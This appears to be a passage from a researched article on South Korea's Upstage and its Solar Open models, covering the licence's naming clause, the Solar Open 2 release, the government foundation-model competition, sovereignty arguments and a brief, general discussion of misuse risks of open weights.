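A start-up that sells a tuned version to insurers can charge what it likes and owes Upstage no share. It must, however, call the model something like "Solar-Claims" and display the credit "Built with Solar". The naming rule covers the model and does not mention the product around it, so the start-up could probably sell an application under its own brand if the application carried the credit. The chip company FuriosaAI has published a compressed version under the same licence and followed the naming rule by calling it *Solar-Open-100B-NVFP4A16*. Developers of compressed copies normally keep the original name anyway, so this example is weak evidence of how burdensome the rule is.

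A developer who wants to combine Solar with one of Meta's Llama models faces conflicting naming rules. Meta's licences for Llama 3.1 and later versions require a similar credit and a model name that begins with "Llama", while Upstage's requires a name that begins with "Solar". "Llama-Solar" would break Upstage's rule, and "Solar-Llama" would probably break Meta's. The developer would need permission from one company or would have to keep the model private.

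A direct merger of Solar Open and a Llama model is unlikely, because developers often merge models by averaging their weights, which requires models of the same shape. The conflict could arise more easily through training data. Meta's rule explicitly covers models that developers improve with Llama's outputs, so a developer who tuned Solar Open on text generated by Llama would face both naming rules. Upstage's licence does not mention outputs, and it is unclear whether a model trained only on text from Solar Open would count as a derivative.

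### Reasons for the clause, and objections to it

In the preamble, Upstage (2026) calls the additions "minimum strategic conditions", meant to help AI spread worldwide and keep the field healthy in the long run. Those aims do not explain why a derivative model's name must begin with "Solar". The likely reason is publicity, since every derivative on Hugging Face would advertise Upstage, which wanted to become better known abroad and could not charge for the weights. The wording is close to Meta's, so Upstage may simply have adapted a clause that a larger company had already tested.

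Kim does not seem to have explained the clause in public, and the reasons in the preamble are Upstage's as a company. When Upstage announced the release in January, Kim called Solar Open "the most Korean yet also global AI" and a turning point for Korean frontier models, according to Digital Today. Wide recognition of the Solar name would serve that ambition, but connecting the clause to it is an inference.

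The main objection is that ordinary open-source licences do not dictate what people call their work. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source software allows a licence to require a different name for a modified version, so that users do not mistake it for the original. Upstage instead requires the shared name, so it has to add a rule against misleading people with it. Compulsory credits also accumulate, and the University of California dropped a similar advertising requirement from its BSD software licence in 1999 after developers complained that products combining many programs needed long lists of acknowledgements.

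These duties are still light by the standards of 2026. ScanCode LicenseDB files the licence under "Permissive", alongside Apache 2.0. Kan and colleagues complain that licences described as open source are becoming more restrictive, citing the Chinese model Kimi K3 as an example. Companies that earn more than $20 million a year from serving models must negotiate a separate agreement before they can offer Kimi K3. Upstage sets no revenue limit and excludes no country or industry. A company that objects to the name can still use Solar Open internally, although a large firm with its own AI brand would probably choose another model for a public product.

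Upstage's earlier history shows how the clause can restrict other developers. Junbum Lee voluntarily credited Upstage in the name OPEN SOLAR KO 10.7B, but that name would break the clause because it begins with "OPEN". If Mistral AI had put the same condition on Mistral 7B in 2023, Upstage would have had to release its first Solar model under a name beginning with "Mistral".

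## Solar Open 2: open weights, a paid product and national strategy

Upstage released Solar Open 2 on 22 July 2026 at a developer event in Gangnam called Solar Open Weight Day. The model was the company's entry for the second round of the Independent AI Foundation Model Project. Two weeks later Upstage was due to start selling a newer model that Kim described as better. By then he was also arguing that South Korea needed its own models because other countries could cut off access to theirs.

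### The release and Kim's reasons for it

Solar Open 2 has 250 billion parameters and uses 15 billion of them for each token. Upstage put the weights on Hugging Face and published a technical report. 이 quotes Kim as saying he wanted to advance the AI research ecosystem by publishing a strong model built with Upstage's own technology. He also wanted to secure Korean leadership in sovereign AI by spreading AI through many industries. Only the first goal is strictly a reason to publish weights, since Upstage could pursue the second with a closed model, although a free download makes adoption cheaper.

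Outside researchers could borrow methods from the release, but they could not rebuild the model. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (Sungrae Park and colleagues, 2026), which lists Kim among its contributors, explains the design and much of the training. It reports that 60% of the pre-training data was synthetic and more than 80% was English. However, it leaves the data for the first two stages of the training that followed "outside the scope of this report". It also identifies the other models used to generate examples of office work only as "capable agent models".

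One of those methods is relevant to the from-scratch rule. The researchers copied 5.69 billion parameters from Solar Open 100B, about 2.3% of the new model, and initialised the rest randomly. In a test on a 200-billion-parameter model, copying the parameters cut the text needed to reach a given error level from 21.5 billion tokens to 12.6 billion. The new model trained on about 12 trillion tokens, so the test covers only the very beginning of training and the overall saving may be much smaller.

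Upstage had trained the copied weights itself, from random values. LG also reused weights from its own previous model, according to *개방형 국산 AI 출격…국가대표 4사4색 전략은* (이, 2026). Both teams passed the second round, so the ministry apparently objects to teams reusing other developers' weights but not their own. This fits Kim's January definition, which concerned borrowing from other developers.

### Can companies run it on two GPUs?

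Kim's main practical argument at the launch was that Solar Open 2 could run on two of Nvidia's B200 processors, while some recent models need 16. He said companies need models they can actually adopt. According to the iNews24 article *업스테이지, 독파모 2차 '솔라 오픈2' 공개…"GPU 2장으로 실무형 AI 구현* (안, 2026), the model fits on two because Nota AI, a member of Upstage's consortium, made a compressed version by storing each parameter with fewer bits and removing some parts of the model.

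The uncompressed model needs more. It uses only 15 billion parameters per token, which saves computation, but all 250 billion must stay in memory because the next token may use different ones. At two bytes each, they occupy 500 GB. An Nvidia H200 has 141 GB, so two hold 282 GB and four hold 564 GB. Upstage's *Solar Open 2* page gives four H200s as the minimum and recommends eight. Kim's claim is therefore true of Nota AI's compressed version, and his comparison is fair only if the models that need 16 processors were compressed too.

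Other design features do reduce the computing needed to run the model. In a standard language model, every layer stores a record of the text so far, which grows as the text gets longer. In Solar Open 2, 36 of the 48 layers store a fixed-size summary instead. Park and colleagues say this cuts the memory and computation for long documents to about a quarter. The model also uses fewer tokens for Korean text, for which other developers' tokenizers need 1.2 to 1.9 times as many.

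Even so, free weights are of limited use to a company without the hardware to run them. Hwang Eun-jin is head of research at Lablup, which manages the training servers for Upstage's consortium. Hwang told 김 (2026), in *[AI리더스] 래블업, 업스테이지 '솔라' 규모 확대 뒷받침…"비결은 복구 자동화* that small firms struggle to get GPUs even when large models are public. Hwang wants the government to support lighter models and cheap GPU access for these firms.

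### What Upstage sells

Developers could also try Solar Open 2 free through an API for a short time. That trial ended on 3 August, and the API for Solar Pro 4 was due to open on 6 August, according to 이 (2026), in *업스테이지, 하반기 AI 모델 2연타…상용 시장 공략 속도*. Testers could switch to the new model by changing the model name in their requests. An Upstage official told 이 that the company would provide its regular API through the Pro line, so anyone who prefers Solar Open 2 must run it themselves or find another company that hosts it.

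Kim wrote on Facebook that Solar Pro 4 was 20 to 30% better than Solar Open 2 at document work, terminal tasks (using a computer through typed commands) and long exchanges involving software tools. He called it small but useful. He did not name the tests, so the figure is hard to check. Terminal work was a known weakness of Solar Open 2. It scored 28.3 on the Terminal Bench Hard benchmark, compared with 41.7 for MiMo-V2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Xiaomi. If Kim meant a relative gain and it applied to this test, Solar Pro 4 would score about 34 to 37.

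The Pro line is separate from the government project, so Upstage publishes the model that the state helped to fund and sells the one it developed commercially. Its engineers probably used what they learned from one on the other, though. At launch, customers could use Solar Pro 4 through the API or in Loom, Upstage's desktop assistant. Whether Upstage has since released Solar Pro 4's weights is unconfirmed.

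Upstage also had separate free and paid models, but it gives away more now. In 2023 it kept its Korean-language abilities for paying customers, whereas Korean is one of the strongest features of Solar Open 2. It now sells access to a newer model that customers don't run themselves. It has also bought AXZ, which runs the Daum web portal, and Timely, an agent platform that about 600 public and educational institutions use, according to DigitalToday. Both businesses can use Upstage's models whether or not the weights are public.

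### The other teams' licences

Upstage was the only one of the four second-round teams to require a name.

| Team | Model | Parameters | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 750 billion | Apache 2.0, replacing LG's own licence |
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 688 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| Motif Technologies | Motif 3 | 314 billion | Non-commercial terms at first, MIT planned |
| Upstage | Solar Open 2 | 250 billion | Upstage Solar License |

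이 reported on 4 August that Motif had so far published only a preview and would use the MIT licence, a permissive licence that requires little more than keeping the copyright notice, for the final version. Motif's non-commercial terms may therefore have been temporary, which makes them weaker evidence that the ministry would have accepted a non-commercial licence in the long run.

The comparison suggests that Upstage did not need the naming duty, either to take part in the project or to permit commercial use. Motif, also a start-up, planned to do without such a duty, which weakens the defence that Upstage needs publicity more than the already famous LG and SK Telecom. A better defence is that the duty is a small burden for most users. Upstage may reasonably prefer some free advertising to none, though developers who dislike the condition can now choose between two large Korean models under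 Apache 2.0.

Upstage may also apply the duty more widely than the licence's wording makes clear. Its page for Solar Open 2 says the requirements cover models that developers "distill" from the model. Distillation usually means training one model to imitate another's outputs, so Upstage seems to think that a model trained on Solar's answers must also carry the Solar name. That would affect many more developers than a rule about modified weights, because developers, including Upstage, commonly generate training data with other companies' models.

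### The second round and after

On 18 August the ministry announced that LG, SK Telecom and Upstage had passed and Motif had not. 안 (2026) reported in *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지⋯"격차 미세⋯고성능 GPU 확대 계획"(상보)* that the scores were close. The first and fourth teams were 4.0 points apart on benchmarks, 2.4 on expert assessment and 5.0 on user ratings.

Upstage did not come first in any of the five parts for which the ministry published results, according to 서 (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*. Motif had the best score on the main international benchmark, 11.9 out of 25 against an average of 9.48. Ryu, the vice minister, said Motif had done worse than the others on usability, according to 정 (2026), in *[뉴스줌인] 독파모 2차전, 벤치마크 1위도 탈락…'사용성'이 승부 갈랐다*. This gives some support to Kim's emphasis on practical use over benchmark scores.

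The published scores do not show whether the licence helped or hurt Upstage. The experts gave up to 15 points for a model's wider impact and the team's plans to contribute, and openness could have counted there. But the ministry published only the average overall score from the expert assessment and the best overall score, which was LG's.

The third round was under way in October. 박 (2026) reported in *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정* that the ministry would choose the final two teams in early 2027, while Herald Economy's *‘국가대표 AI’ LG·SK텔레콤·업스테이지 ‘통과’…모티프 ‘탈락’* (2026) said it would do so at the end of 2026.

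### Kim's national argument

Kim argued for sovereign AI at a media day in Seoul on 16 June, after a reporter asked about a US government decision to block foreign nationals from Anthropic's latest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to 안 (2026), in *[현장] '美 미토스 사태'가 낳은 교훈⋯업스테이지 대표 "정부 지원 10배 늘려야*, Kim replied that AI had become a national strategic asset and that a country with the core technology could cut off supply whenever it chose. He said switching to Chinese technology would not solve this because China could do the same. He concluded that South Korea had to develop its own technology as far as it could.

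Neither 안 nor DigitalToday gives the legal basis or duration of the US block, and what became of it is unconfirmed. Kim's argument requires only that a government could impose such a block at short notice, and even a brief one would show that.

He also saw an opportunity for exports. Kim said that South Korea should become a big shrimp, a reference to the Korean proverb that a shrimp's back breaks when whales fight. Countries in Europe, the Middle East and Asia were approaching Upstage to design AI together, he said, partly because they regard South Korea as neutral between the United States and China. DigitalToday does not report him naming any of these countries.

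Kim then asked for more than ten times the current level of state support. He called the government's GPUs timely but insufficient, perhaps because of how long training takes. Upstage says Solar Open 2 took 2 million GPU-hours to train. On 480 GPUs, the number it used for Solar Open 100B, that would take about 174 days of continuous work. The project evaluates teams roughly every six months, which would leave little time to repeat a failed run.

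A tenfold increase is still a very large request. The government had offered Upstage 512 B200s for 2025, and ten times that is more than 5,000. By October the consortium had doubled its training servers, from 60 to 120. Kim also had an interest in the request, since Upstage would receive some of the money and was preparing to list on the stock market. The compute figures support asking for more, but Kim doesn't explain in his reported remarks why the increase should be tenfold.

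### Do open weights help with sovereignty?

Open weights protect users from the kind of cut-off Kim described. If a government orders a foreign company to stop serving Koreans, a hospital in Busan that uses the company's API loses access at once. A hospital that has downloaded Solar Open 2 can keep running it, and the licence is irrevocable for users who comply with its terms.

However, the same is true of a Chinese model that the hospital has already downloaded. Kim's warning about China applies mainly to API access, future versions and licence terms. Some Chinese developers have begun to exclude South Korea from their licences. Korean users have little reason to prefer Solar for its quality. In Upstage's own tests, Solar averaged 85.4 on nine Korean benchmarks and the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 84.9. Without the three benchmarks that Upstage created, the averages are 83.9 and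 83.6. A Korean company that chooses Solar therefore mostly gains more dependable terms and a domestic supplier.

South Korea could also protect itself with a closed model on Korean servers. Open weights add protection from Upstage itself, which might raise its prices, fail or come under foreign influence. Foreign influence is plausible because the company has foreign shareholders. Edaily's *업스테이지, 엔비디아 투자 받는다…‘솔라’ 글로벌 공략 확대* (2026) reported in November that Upstage expected an investment from Nvidia, after earlier investments from Amazon and AMD. An investment does not give these companies control, but users who have the weights have less reason to worry about foreign influence. Open weights would also reassure foreign governments that do not want to depend on South Korea. Kim did not make this argument in his reported remarks, though it would strengthen his case for Korea as a neutral supplier.

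There is some tension between calling AI a strategic asset and letting anyone download a model. Upstage's licence excludes no country, so American and Chinese rivals can study Solar Open 2 and build on it. The most plausible explanation is that the strategic asset is the ability to train the next model, and Upstage keeps most of what that requires, including its engineers and training code. On this view, a published model shows what the country can do and loses value quickly anyway. Kim's request to the government fits this reading, because he asked for more support to improve models, not for limits on who could use them.

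Hardware is a more serious problem for his argument. Upstage trains Solar on Nvidia processors and recommends them for running it, and a US government that can block access to models can also restrict chips. Upstage plans to combine its models with Korean-made AI processors, which would reduce its dependence on Nvidia for running them, but training at this scale would probably still need Nvidia for now.

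### What Upstage sells abroad

In November 2026 Upstage signed a partnership with Cohere, a Canadian company that makes language models for businesses. The Korea Herald's *Upstage teams up with Canada's Cohere for sovereign AI solutions* (2026) reports that Upstage will connect Solar Pro, Solar Mini and its document software to North, Cohere's platform for AI agents. Customers will be able to run the combined product on their own machines or in a private cloud. The companies are targeting organisations with strict data security rules.

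Solar Open is not among the products named. The partners are selling control over data, which is also a reason to download open weights, but here the customer gets that control through a contract for commercial models. The open models may help Upstage start talks about such contracts, but there is no evidence yet that they directly produce foreign sales.

In June Kim had spoken of interest from countries in Europe, the Middle East and Asia. The deal with Cohere, a Canadian company, shows that an AI developer outside the United States and China wants to work with Upstage, but it does not confirm the wider interest Kim described. It is weaker evidence of exports, because the partners say only that they plan to expand from South Korea into the rest of the Asia-Pacific region. At first, Cohere may gain as much access to Korean customers as Upstage gains to foreign ones.

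### Misuse and safety

Publishing weights makes some safety measures harder to enforce. A company that offers a model through an API can monitor requests and block a customer who uses the model for crime. Once the weights are public, the company can't do either when people run the model on their own machines, and users can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. This matters more for a model like Solar Open 2, which Upstage built to write code and operate software.

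Upstage trained Solar Open 2 for safety. Park and colleagues made twelve specialist versions of the model, one of them for safety, and then trained a single model to match each specialist on the relevant requests. In their blind comparison over 835 turns of Korean conversation, judges preferred Solar Open 2's answers in 44.1% of turns and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's in 26.6%. Solar's lead was widest on alignment, honesty and safety, which the researchers attribute to Korean norms about which requests are harmful.

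That is useful evidence about ordinary conversations in Korean, but it comes from the developer, and the researchers do not say whether the judges were people or another model. They report no standard safety benchmark and no tests of whether the model could help with a cyberattack or of how easily someone could remove its refusals. The government's second-round evaluation included safety as one of seven areas in a 15-point benchmark, according to 서. The four teams averaged 13.05 points, but the ministry did not publish separate safety scores.

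Kim's reported remarks at the June media day and the July launch are about performance, cost and supply. They do not mention misuse of open weights or what a developer owes the public after releasing them. He may have discussed these questions elsewhere, so his silence on these two occasions is weak evidence of his views.
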